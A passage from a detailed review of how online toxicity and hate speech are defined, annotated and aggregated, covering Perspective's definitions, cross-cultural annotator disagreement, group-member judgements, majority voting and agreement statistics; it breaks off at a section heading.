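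Perspective also scores narrower attributes, but their definitions are short and loose. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a study by Google and Jigsaw staff, gives the definition of an insult as an "insulting, inflammatory, or negative comment" about a person or group. This is partly circular and would cover a fair but unfavourable review of a chef. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw does not explain how such attributes relate to toxicity or whether they cover all of it.

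### "And" or "or"

Jigsaw got its training labels from workers on the crowdwork platform Crowdflower. At least ten people rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. The instructions that Rieder and Skop quote differ from the public definition. They cover a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave or stop sharing their perspective.

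Hartmann and colleagues read this as a change from "and" to "or". The public definition requires a comment to be both rude (or disrespectful, or unreasonable) and likely to drive people away, while the instructions require only one of the two. The instructions also weaken "likely" to "somewhat likely" and include comments that may make people fall silent without leaving.

Suppose someone writes, "That's a damn stupid argument, but here are the figures you wanted." The comment is rude, but the person who gets the figures will probably stay. It is toxic if a comment only has to be rude or likely to make people leave, but not if it has to be both. The same is true of a polite comment that gives away the ending of a television series, which may make people leave.

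The difference could be large. In a set of 1,000 comments, suppose 150 are rude, 80 are likely to drive people away, and 50 are both. Only those 50 meet the public definition of toxic, which requires both traits, but 180 count as toxic under the annotators' instructions, which require either one. A model that reproduced the annotators' labels perfectly would flag all 180, and only 28% of its flags would meet the definition users had read.

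How annotators understood the instructions is less certain. "Or otherwise" could mean that rudeness is one of several ways to drive people away, which would make the effect on readers the test. The wording also varies between Jigsaw's accounts. Goyal and colleagues say they used the same template as earlier Jigsaw work, but their definition includes "that is likely", as the public version does. Perhaps the staff regarded the two versions as equivalent, but an annotator who took the words literally would not.

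The rating scale adds another difficulty. Goyal and colleagues used a version that scores "very toxic" as −2, "toxic" as −1, "unsure" as 0 and "not toxic" as 1, which treats doubt as a level of toxicity between "toxic" and "not toxic". An annotator who is unsure because a comment contains unfamiliar slang may well think it is either harmless or vicious, and nothing in between.

### Do toxic comments drive people away?

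The definition also makes a testable assumption about behaviour. In a field experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) removed toxic content from social media feeds. According to Hartmann and colleagues, this caused users to spend less time on the platforms, consume less content and see fewer advertisements. So toxic content seems, on average, to have been holding people's attention.

Two observational studies support the same conclusion. Rathje and colleagues found that hostility towards the other side was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets on Facebook and Twitter. Saveski and colleagues found that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply trees. These findings are weaker evidence about cause, because a divisive topic may produce both the insults and the replies. The experiment largely avoids this problem because the researchers changed what people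 saw.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same content repels some readers and engages others, and that Jigsaw mistook a reaction that depends on the reader for a property of the text. This seems right, but the experiment doesn't show that toxic comments never drive people away. Suppose 100 people would each spend 10 minutes in a discussion. A vicious comment makes 10 of them leave at once, and 30 others stay an extra 5 minutes to argue. Total time rises from 1,000 minutes to 1,050, even though a tenth of the participants left. Those who leave may also be the people the comment attacked, who were Jigsaw's original concern.

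A site could run a better test by checking whether individuals who receive a high-scoring reply post again in the same thread less often than similar people who receive a low-scoring one. Without such evidence, the second half of the definition rests on annotators' guesses about how strangers will behave. A developer could drop that half and measure only rudeness, but would lose the main reason for caring about the score.

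### Toxic, offensive, abusive, hateful

Other projects define these words differently. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) compares 23 papers. Several come from GermEval and SemEval, two series of competitions in which teams build classifiers for shared data. GermEval's 2021 definition of toxicity includes sarcasm, accusations of lying and "shouting" in capital letters. SemEval's 2020 definition of offensive language covers insults and threats against a person or group, and any swearing, even when it is aimed at no one. Wiegand and colleagues (2019) counted hate speech as offensive language, whereas Davidson and colleagues (2017) had separated the two.

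The papers also disagree about how the words relate. Fortuna and colleagues treat toxicity as a type of offensive speech, while Risch and colleagues, who merged 43 datasets, do the reverse. Both can be right only if the two words cover exactly the same comments. Wiegand and colleagues use "offensive" and "abusive" as synonyms, but GermEval's 2018 organisers treat abuse as one kind of offensive language, alongside insults and profanity.

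Some of these contradictions may be careless phrasing. Pachinger and colleagues, for example, took one relation from a passing remark in an analysis of classifier errors. But the different definitions cause trouble when someone combines datasets. If one team labels all swearing "toxic" and another labels only attacks on people, a model trained on both datasets receives opposite labels for similar comments. In *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, Shahi and Majchrzak (2025) found no common definition across the 140 publications they reviewed. They say that combining datasets helps when the datasets have similar definitions and content.

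Platforms and lawmakers have other purposes. Meta forbids "hateful conduct", which it defines as direct attacks on people because of protected characteristics such as race or religion. The definition excludes attacks on ideas and institutions. Laws usually restrict overlapping categories such as incitement, threats and harassment rather than defining hate speech as a single thing. The United Nations' Rabat Plan of Action proposes judging incitement by context, speaker, intent, content, extent and likelihood.

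These definitions can lead to different labels for a sentence like "Muslims are lovely people, but they shouldn't be allowed to vote here." It is not offensive under SemEval's 2020 definition, because it contains no insult, threat or swearing. It is hateful conduct under Meta's policy, which covers calls to exclude people because of their religion. Under Perspective's definition, the answer depends on which readers the annotator has in mind. The tone is polite, but many people would find the demand unreasonable. Muslim members of the forum might well leave, but an annotator who imagines a typical reader may not expect anyone to leave.

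"This bloody printer has eaten my essay" reverses the first two results. It is offensive under SemEval's definition because it contains swearing, but Meta's policy doesn't prohibit it. So a classifier could follow SemEval's definition perfectly and be wrong about both sentences under Meta's policy.

The Rabat test requires facts that neither sentence contains. The remark about Muslims is more dangerous when a minister makes it at a rally before an election than when an anonymous user posts it to three readers. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, observe that the law can protect a remark that a platform may remove, and that one dataset can label it toxic and another non-toxic, without inconsistency.

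"Hate speech" has a more settled core than "toxicity". *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compared definitions of hate speech from five organisations, including the United Nations and UNESCO, and five social media platforms. All ten describe hostile content aimed at a group with some protected characteristic, though the list of characteristics varies. They differ more over whether to mention dehumanisation, exclusion or violence.

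### Asking for an opinion or giving a rule

Annotators receive a definition as an instruction, which can be descriptive or prescriptive. Under a descriptive instruction, such as "Do you find this comment toxic?", they give their own view. Under a prescriptive one, such as "Label a comment hateful if it calls for denying people rights because of their religion," they apply a rule whether or not they agree with it.

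The same labels mean different things under each kind of instruction. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators mark the comment about Muslim voters and 40 do not. If the instruction was descriptive, the 40 have made no mistake. The labels show that 60% of the annotators object to the comment, which is a valid measure of opinion if the annotators understood the question and resemble the population whose opinion matters. Removing the disagreement would lose information.

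If the annotators were applying the rule about religion and rights, the 40 were wrong, because the comment plainly meets it. The developer should train them better or rewrite the rule. Validity then depends on whether the rule defines the concept well and whether annotators apply it correctly, and high agreement helps to show only that they apply it correctly.

A platform that enforces a published policy needs prescriptive instructions, because users should be able to predict what it will remove. A researcher studying how a population reacts to political insults needs descriptive ones. Problems arise when someone collects opinions and then treats them as correct or incorrect applications of a rule.

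Perspective's instructions use words such as "rude" and "unreasonable", which invite personal judgement, but Crowdflower workers first had to pass a test on examples with "correct" answers. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar procedure for their study. Candidates answered 50 screening questions, saw an explanation after each mistake and needed at least 75% accuracy. The company that recruited them then chose the candidates with the highest accuracy. The researchers left out ambiguous examples about the identity groups they were studying, because they did not want to impose correct answers there.

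Screening sensibly excludes people who click at random, but it also excludes careful people whose idea of toxicity differs from Jigsaw's. The remaining annotators therefore probably agree more than the public would. Their labels are neither a fair sample of opinion nor the product of one precise rule.

Jigsaw built another set of Perspective models without writing a definition for annotators. The New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million comments that its moderators had already handled, along with the moderators' tags. One resulting score estimates how likely the newspaper would be to reject a comment. This construct is unusually clear because it refers to the decisions of a known group of people. But Rieder and Skop quote a former community editor who said that most rejected comments were simply tagged "inflammatory", and that the staff would have used finer tags if they had known the data would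 train a model. Other news sites also use the rejection score, and so adopt the Times's idea of a good comment.

### Replacing one question with ten

A developer who wants a rule more precise than "Is this hateful?" can break the concept into smaller questions. Girón and colleagues use ten:

1. Does the text target people because of a protected characteristic?
2. Is it derogatory or hostile towards them?
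3. Does it contain a slur?
4. Does it dehumanise or vilify them?
5. Does it blame them for society's problems?
6. Does it advocate discrimination or exclusion?
7. Does it threaten them or wish them harm?
8. Does it encourage or endorse violence?
9. Does the writer endorse the message, rather than quote or mock it?
10. Would a reasonable member of the group feel attacked?

A language model answers each question without seeing its other answers, and it isn't asked whether the text is hate speech. The answers form a profile of ten ones and zeros, so 1,024 profiles are possible. The comment about Muslim voters might get "yes" to questions 1, 6, 9 and 10 and "no" to the rest, which gives 1000010011. The researchers train a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no branches, on an existing hate speech dataset to turn each profile into a verdict.

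They compared this method with asking the same models directly whether a text was hate speech. With this method, the largest Mistral model's AUC rose from 0.625 to 0.802 on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, and from 0.877 to 0.956 on HateCheck. The smallest of the eight models gained little and did slightly worse on two of the five test sets.

Splitting up the concept explains only some of these gains. The checklist prompts also included worked examples, and the tree had learned from human labels in other datasets. The direct prompts had neither. A fairer comparison is with models that the researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, on the same labelled data. These models nearly always did better than the checklist on new texts from the dataset they had learned from. On other datasets, the checklist had the higher average AUC in 8 of 24 comparisons. Five of those eight came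 after training on HateXplain, and none came after training on Measuring Hate Speech, the largest dataset. The checklist usually lost less accuracy on new datasets but often started from a lower level.

Its main advantage is that people can see where a verdict came from. In one example, the model judged a violent song lyric to be a quotation that the writer did not endorse, so the tree classified it as not hateful, although the dataset's annotators had labelled it hateful. A critic can dispute question 9 in particular. Girón and colleagues treat several such disagreements as the annotators' mistakes, but that assumes the checklist is the better standard, which is part of what the study was supposed to find out.

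The checklist also leaves two loose judgements in place. Question 10 depends on who counts as a "reasonable" member of the group. And because the tree is trained on existing labels, how much each answer matters depends on what was labelled as hate in each dataset. The trees' results depended mostly on dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement. Question 1 had little effect, although all ten official definitions require a protected target. The researchers' explanation is that texts which dehumanise or threaten people usually have such a target anyway. But a tree based mainly on slurs, threats and dehumanisation could easily fail to flag the polite demand to take away Muslims' votes.

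### Toxicity as an event between people

Both the checklist and Perspective classify a piece of text. Berezin and colleagues argue that toxicity belongs instead to an event in which somebody reads or hears a message in a particular setting. Under their Contextual Stress Framework, the event is toxic if the audience perceives a violation of relevant norms and this perception causes stress. A vicious message in Chinese therefore has low toxicity if its only recipient can't read Chinese, whatever the sender intended. An unwelcome flirtatious joke can be toxic even if the speaker meant it kindly.

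*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* provides some evidence that the setting affects people's judgements. In its experiments, annotators judged a larger share of comments toxic when they could see the context. Berezin and colleagues want more than extra context for a classifier, however. In their framework, a change of audience can change the correct answer, so context does more than help people find a fixed property of the text.

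They write an event as *e* = (*x*, *C*, *a*), where *x* is the message, *C* the context and *a* a reader or group of readers. Two quantities, each between 0 and 1, describe the audience's reaction:

- ν(*e*) is how strongly the audience perceives a norm violation.
- σ(*e*) is how much stress the message causes through that perception.

The toxicity of the event for this audience is τ(*e*) = *g*(ν(*e*), σ(*e*)), where *g* must be zero when either quantity is zero and must never fall when either rises. Either the product or the minimum of the two quantities would meet these conditions. Toxicity for a group is the weighted average of its members' values, *T* = Σ *w*τ, where the weights *w* add up to 1.

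Suppose 100 people read the comment about Muslim voters, and 5 of them are Muslim. For each Muslim reader, ν is 0.9 and σ is 0.8, so the product is 0.72. For each of the others, ν is 0.5 and σ is 0.1, so the product is 0.05. With equal weights, the group's score is about 0.08. If the five Muslim readers, as the comment's targets, together get half the weight, the score is about 0.39. The framework allows either weighting but requires the developer to state it. Developers of ordinary classifiers make a similar choice when they select annotators, often without disclosing it.

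The strongest objection is that harm then depends on the listener's sensitivity. A Muslim reader who has seen such remarks every day for years may feel little stress. If σ falls from 0.8 to 0.1, that reader's value falls from 0.72 to 0.09, so the remark becomes one-eighth as toxic because its target has got used to it. Conversely, a devout churchgoer may regard an accurate report about a bishop's finances as a serious violation and be very upset by it, so the report could also score 0.72.

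Berezin and colleagues partly answer this. They separate measurement from enforcement, so a forum can record that the report distressed someone and still leave it up. They also require developers to state which norms they are using, and a forum's norms might explicitly permit criticism of the clergy. But ν measures *perceived* violation, and the churchgoer may perceive one even if the forum's rules allow the report. The developer could instead ask how a reasonable reader would react, as in the checklist's tenth question, but would then have to decide which readers are reasonable.

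Stress is also hard to measure outside a laboratory. Researchers can test hormone levels or heart rate in a small study, but Berezin and colleagues warn that collecting such signals more widely could become surveillance. Replies are easier to collect, but an angry reply may express political disagreement, and organised groups can fake distress to get a post removed. Withdrawal is another possible sign, but somebody who stops posting may have given up on the discussion, like the people Jigsaw first worried about, or may have stopped for an unrelated reason. The framework requires a system to treat missing evidence as uncertainty, so a system that followed it would often have to decline to give a score.

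## How annotators' culture, identity and values change the labels

Annotators given the definition "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable" still have to decide what is unreasonable, and they often disagree. Researchers usually averaged these disagreements away, but in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) looked for patterns in them.

In one study, 641 American crowdworkers rated 15 posts and answered questionnaires about their attitudes. Five posts expressed prejudice against black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing but attacked nobody. Workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did conservatives (−0.44). The workers' own race mattered much less. Black workers rated the anti-black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average,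 white workers rated them 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

People with traditional values tended to be more tolerant of the anti-black posts but found the swearing more offensive (0.25). A model trained only on their labels would therefore learn to react to swearing and overlook prejudice. A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found similar links between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-black posts, though fewer of its associations were statistically significant.

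Sap and colleagues recruited only Americans, and later researchers wanted to know whether annotators in other countries would differ even more.

### Offensiveness in 21 countries

The largest test so far is D3CODE, a dataset that Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) built with 4,309 participants from 21 countries in eight regions. All said their English was good. They rated 4,554 English comments from two Jigsaw datasets on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" (0) to "extremely offensive" (4). Each person rated 40 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each comment.

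Half the participants read a definition of extremely offensive language, which covered profanity and strongly rude or vulgar language that uses hurtful words to insult a person or group. The other half used their own idea of offensiveness. Everyone then answered 36 questions about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, found that average ratings were highest in the Arab region (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and several other Asian countries), at 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional differences remained after the researchers controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status. The definition reduced the differences only slightly. This is some evidence that a better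 guideline would not produce worldwide agreement, although the definition was short and described only the top of the scale.

Moral values explained part of the pattern. People who scored one point above their country's average on care, the wish to avoid harming others, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The same difference on purity, a concern with bodily and spiritual contamination, went with ratings 0.05 points higher. Countries' average scores on these values had no statistically significant effect, but 21 countries are too few to rule one out.

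Some of this may come from how people use rating scales. Someone who tends to pick high numbers will agree strongly with moral statements and also rate comments as very offensive, even if the two opinions are unrelated. If this habit is more common in some regions, it would produce regional differences in ratings even when people agree about which comments are worse, which would be a failure of measurement invariance. People also differed in how readily they admitted confusion. Participants from North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. The African participants are unlikely to have understood the American comments better, so some of them were probably guessing.

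China's average was below 0.6, but its ratings need particular caution because more than two-thirds of its participants were aged 30 to 50, compared with less than half in every other country. The main regional results held with China excluded.

D3CODE also overstates how much people disagree about ordinary comments. The researchers chose half the comments because their toxicity scores were around 0.5, a sign that earlier annotators had probably disagreed about them. Another 40% mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation, and these produced the most disagreement between regions. *Online hate ratings vary by extremes* (Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues, 2019) found in 5,665 crowd ratings that people agree more at the ends of a hate scale than in the middle. A random sample would contain many more comments like thank-you notes and questions about opening hours, and people in all 21 countries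 would presumably rate most of those alike.

Regional disagreements over which comments are offensive do not simply follow the line between Western and non-Western regions. One comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes. Most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab region called it offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Sinosphere and the Indian region did not.

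### Five countries that share a language

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compared hate speech labels from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Its dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 posts. Five people from each country labelled every post "hate" or "non-hate", and the majority label became that country's label. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of posts. Labels from pairs of countries matched on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

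Two panels of five people will often disagree even if they come from the same place, so Lee and colleagues also drew random panels from the 25 labels for each post, ignoring nationality. Two random panels disagreed on about 19% of posts, compared with about 21% for two national panels. Most of the disagreement between countries would therefore have arisen even if nationality made no difference.

Nationality still had some effect. Singapore and South Africa fell 7 percentage points below the random panels, far more than chance would produce, while Australia and Britain were almost 3 points above them. Some of the gap may come from recruitment, because the Singaporeans worked through a different platform from the other three groups.

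*Seeing Hate Differently* (Cai and Zafarani, 2025) used the same data to compare individuals. Pairs of Singaporeans agreed less often than pairs made up of a Singaporean and an American. People from the same country therefore don't necessarily have more similar ideas of hate than people from different countries.

Lee and colleagues examined 400 disputed posts and attributed 44% of the disagreements to ambiguity, especially sarcasm, and 38% to subjective factors such as opinions on divisive topics. Annotators can also disagree because some lack background knowledge. One post was a joke about trees in Harlem serving as free public transport, and South Africa was the only country where most annotators labelled it "non-hate". A reader who doesn't know that Harlem is a historically black part of New York can't see that the joke likens black people to monkeys. One further fact might settle this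 kind of disagreement, as in Gallie's dispute about oils and tempera.

### Members of the targeted group

For a post about Muslims, whether an annotator is Muslim may be more relevant than their nationality. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups. A language model wrote the original posts, and the researchers added machine-written conversations around many of them. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders judged how toxic it would be *to that group*.

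Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Two random trios of annotators would also disagree fairly often, so the direction of the disagreement is more informative than the total. Outsiders more often called a post toxic when members did not, especially for posts about women, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and black people. For posts about Asians, by contrast, Asian annotators more often called a post toxic when outsiders did not. For posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common.

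Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become more sensitive about certain groups and so overestimate the harm. This seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues, who found that LGBTQ annotators tended to rate attacks on their own group as *more* toxic than other people did, but the two studies used different posts and asked different questions. Outsiders who have to guess what would hurt someone else may prefer to give a higher rating.

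Members of the same group can also disagree across countries. *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) studied ableism (prejudice against disabled people) by asking 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate 100 comments from 0 to 10. Some of the Indian participants rated Hindi translations.

Indian participants gave slightly higher ableism ratings than Americans to the comments that the source dataset classed as ableist, averaging 6.97 compared with 6.47. Americans gave higher ratings to patronising praise. They rated "It's amazing how positive you are!" 5.28, while Indians rated it 1.63 and often described such remarks as encouraging. Americans rated "Are you sure your partner loves you?" only 0.67, as they thought it rude but said it could apply to anyone. Indians rated it 8.13, and one explained that such comments made disabled people wonder whether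 a partner had stayed out of pity.

Indian participants rated the Hindi versions as slightly less toxic when they used the informal word for "you", *tū*, rather than the polite *āp*. When the speaker asked why someone didn't get better glasses, participants thought the casual version came from a friend, while the polite one sounded like a stranger prying. English does not mark this difference, so a model cannot learn it from an English dataset.

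Each comment received only three to five ratings, so the scores for single comments are rough. Phutane and Vashistha also treat the Indian participants' ratings inconsistently. They use these ratings as the truth when they judge language models, but they say that the same participants were "overlooking" the dismissive tone of patronising praise, which implies that the ratings were wrong.

### How much of the disagreement is cultural?

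Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tried to answer this across many datasets. They screened 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that recorded both demographics and where the raters came from. These include D3CODE and CREHate, as well as datasets of chatbot conversations and generated images.

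They analysed the ratings with multilevel models. The idea is that a rating may be high because the comment is nasty, because the rater is harsh or because people from the rater's culture tend to rate that way, and the model estimates these influences together. In simplified notation:

*H*ᵢⱼ = β + *c*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here *H*ᵢⱼ is the rating that person *i* gives to item *j*, and β is the overall average. The shift for the rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey, is *c*ᵢ. The rater's personal harshness is *u*ᵢ, the item's severity is *v*ⱼ, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder. Suppose the average rating is 1.0, the rater's zone adds 0.2, the rater's harshness adds 0.5 and the comment's severity adds 1.2. The predicted rating is 2.9. If the person chose 3, the remainder is 0.1.

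The researchers tested whether culture matters by fitting the model with and without the culture term, *c*ᵢ. Without it, any cultural difference shows up as personal harshness, *u*ᵢ. If adding *c*ᵢ lowers the variance of *u*ᵢ from, say, 0.40 to 0.38, culture accounts for 5% of the variation between raters.

Cultural zone improved predictions in six of the eight datasets, even after controlling for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. But the effect was small. On its own, cultural zone reduced the variance between raters by an average of 5.08%, compared with 5.25% for demographics. The average for cultural zone falls to about 3% without the CulturalFrames dataset, where the reduction was 18%. Raters from each culture in CulturalFrames judged different images, so the effect of culture is harder to separate from the effect of the images.

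Davani and colleagues found a similar pattern in D3CODE. Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Agreement within regions was also low, at 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between people from different regions was 0.09 to 0.11. *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues, 2018) had already reported this pattern.

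But these percentages can miss some cultural disagreement, because the term *c*ᵢ moves all of a person's ratings up or down by the same amount. Suppose people in one country give comment A a 3 and comment B a 1, while people in another give A a 1 and B a 3. Both countries average 2, so the estimated cultural effect is zero, even though they disagree about both comments. The ableism ratings show part of this pattern, since the averages were close but the scores for some comments were far apart. A low share of variance therefore means that cultures differ little in general harshness, though they may still differ a good deal over particular comments.

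Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups according to whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if raters from exactly one group would probably find it unsafe. For example, all five raters from the traditional, self-expressive group found an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church offensive, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive group did. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items were culturally sensitive, and these would be wrongly labelled safe in a dataset without raters from the relevant group.

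The 10% figure is a share of all the items the researchers could test, although the paper's conclusion describes it as a share of the unsafe ones. Leaving out one group would miss only part of that 10%. In D3CODE, leaving out the traditional, survival-oriented group would miss 289 of 4,453 items, or 6.5%, while leaving out the secular, survival-oriented group would miss only 12. Under a stricter threshold for calling an item sensitive, the overall rate falls to about 3%.

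Chance alone can also cause a comment to be classified as culturally sensitive. Suppose culture has no effect, and every rater has a 30% chance of calling a certain comment unsafe. With five raters in each of the four groups, this would happen about 9% of the time. Chance matters less for comments that nearly everyone finds harmless, but a comparison with random groups, like the one Lee and colleagues made, would help show how much of the 10% is cultural.

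### Why group averages do not predict individuals

Even a real difference between groups may be a poor guide to any one member. Inferring a person's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether information about annotators' groups helps a model predict their labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Their basic model learned from each annotator's own past labels. A second version also had a component for each gender, age group, level of education or sexual orientation. A third had the same components, but with annotators assigned to groups at random.

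Using annotators' real demographic groups did not significantly improve on the basic model, and random groups did just as well. For women, the F1 scores were 62.2 for the basic model, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar result for large language models. Training on gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of an individual's ratings, but training on that person's own annotations improved them by a relatively large margin.

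Groups may differ despite these results. Orlikowski and colleagues had at least 20 labels from each annotator, and those labels may already reveal whatever the annotator's gender or age would have predicted. Group membership can still be useful for predicting how someone with no earlier labels will rate a comment. The study also treated toxicity broadly, and group membership might matter more for comments about the groups themselves.

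### Culturally contested or personally contested?

For most comments, people within the same country disagree a great deal about toxicity, and people from different countries disagree slightly more. Toxicity is therefore usually better described as "personally contested" than "culturally contested", if the latter means that people within a culture mostly agree and cultures disagree with one another. Some personal differences, however, come from scale habits, guesses or missing knowledge rather than disputes about what people should be allowed to say.

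Culture still matters to developers because a big enough pool of annotators largely averages out personal differences, but not a cultural difference if the whole pool comes from one culture. D3CODE's figures suggest that individuals differ in harshness with a standard deviation of very roughly 0.8 points. With five annotators, chance would typically move the average by about 0.36 points, which is close to the 0.39 gap between the Arab region and Oceania. With 100 annotators, chance would typically move it by only 0.08, but if all 100 came from Oceania, the gap would remain and the developer would just have a more reliable measure of Oceania's view.

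Annotators from different cultures also seem to disagree most about subjects such as religion, sexuality and gender. A moderation system that handles insults between gamers equally well everywhere may still apply one region's view of homosexuality to everyone else.

### Whose judgement should count

Sap and colleagues left open whose perspective a toxicity detector should adopt, and later researchers have given different answers. Suvarna and colleagues want members of the targeted group to set the standard, while Davani and colleagues say their work does not support treating any cultural group's labels as more "correct" than another's. These positions are easier to reconcile if the labels are for different purposes, because members of a group have some special authority on what degrades that group, but nobody has it on what is offensive in general.

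In support of their view, Suvarna and colleagues report that a model trained on members' labels reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for one trained on outsiders' labels and 74.9% for one trained on a majority vote of both. But they scored all three models against members' labels, and so treated those labels as correct. The test set had only 669 posts, so the model trained on members' labels beat the majority-vote model by about two posts.

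The reasons for asking *the targeted group* are better. Its members are more likely to recognise coded insults, and they bear the consequences when a site removes too much or too little. If outsiders are overcautious, a site may delete the group's own jokes and reclaimed slurs while trying to protect it. However, members disagree with one another. Disabled Americans find some remarks demeaning that many disabled Indians find kind, so a global site must go against one group's judgment when it decides whether to remove them. Some toxic exchanges, such as a vicious quarrel about cycle lanes, have no targeted group to ask.

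*The local community* understands its own slang and politics, and has to live with the rules. But the majority in a community may share the prejudice that a comment expresses. One CREHate post congratulated Uganda on fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from the secular, self-expressive countries labelled it hateful, compared with one of five from the secular, survival-oriented group. If a country's majority is hostile to gay people, its labels will measure local opinion accurately but do little to protect the people the comment attacks. Davani and colleagues warn that defining harm by cultural values can conflict with equality for marginalised groups within a society.

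*The general public* is the right choice of annotators when a score is meant to describe public opinion, for example in a study of what voters find acceptable from politicians. Such a study needs a nearly random sample, which English speakers on crowdwork platforms and survey panels don't provide, even when they come from 21 countries. When the majority decides the label, people who miss an insult can also outvote the few who understand it.

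*Trained experts* make most sense under prescriptive instructions, where training can correct wrong answers. An expert on extremist slang may notice a coded threat that other annotators miss. But expertise doesn't reveal how offensive Brazilians find a post, and experts may agree closely only because they learned the same manual. D3CODE, CREHate and ModelCitizens all used lay annotators, so they cannot show whether experts would have produced more valid labels.

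A single comment may need more than one kind of judge. If a comment says that Muslims are lovely people who shouldn't be allowed to vote, a site could ask Muslims whether it degrades them and trained moderators whether it breaks the rules. The people who run and use the site would still have to decide whether to have a rule against such comments, however many labels it collected.

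## How many judgements are combined into one label

After choosing annotators, a developer has to combine their answers into one label, usually by majority vote. The result can depend on how many annotators come from each group. In an invented example, 70% of community A and 20% of community B find a comment toxic. If 80% of the annotators come from B, 30% of the whole pool find the comment toxic (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20%), and the label is "not toxic". If 80% come from A, the figure is 60% and the label is "toxic". The label switches when A's share of the pool passes 60%, even though opinion within each community stays the same.

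Many datasets have only three annotators per comment, so the label also depends on which three happen to be chosen. Three people drawn at random from the pool that is mostly B would still produce a "toxic" majority about 22% of the time, compared with 65% for the pool that is mostly A. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority labels can therefore be inconsistent. If two posts contain the same phrase but go to different annotators, one may be labelled "hateful" and the other not, even though every annotator applied a consistent standard.

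### Measuring agreement

Researchers often report how far annotators agree using Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

For yes-or-no labels, *D*ₒ is the share of pairs of labels on the same comment that differ, and *D*ₑ is the share that would differ if the pairs were drawn at random from all the labels. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

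Suppose two annotators label the same 10 comments. They agree that 2 are toxic and 6 are not, and they disagree on the other 2, so *D*ₒ is 0.2. Of their 20 labels, 6 are "toxic" and 14 are "not toxic", so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 6 × 14 / (20 × 19), or 0.44. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.44 = 0.55.

Now suppose they both say "not toxic" for 8 comments and split over the other 2. They still agree on 80% of the comments, but *D*ₑ falls to 0.19 and alpha to −0.06, because they never agreed that a comment was toxic. Raw agreement can hide this problem when toxic comments are rare. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a collection of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of annotators called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but annotators unanimously called only 1.3% hate speech.

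Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. Labels for toxicity and hate usually fall well short of this standard. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) reports an alpha of 0.43 to 0.49 for hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, and cites an earlier figure of 0.38 for tweets about refugees. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) reports 0.53 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar statistic, for sexism in Arabic YouTube comments. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants had some disagreement about 85% of comments. Even when they all agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, say, a threat or an insult.

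### Carelessness, unclear guidelines and real disputes

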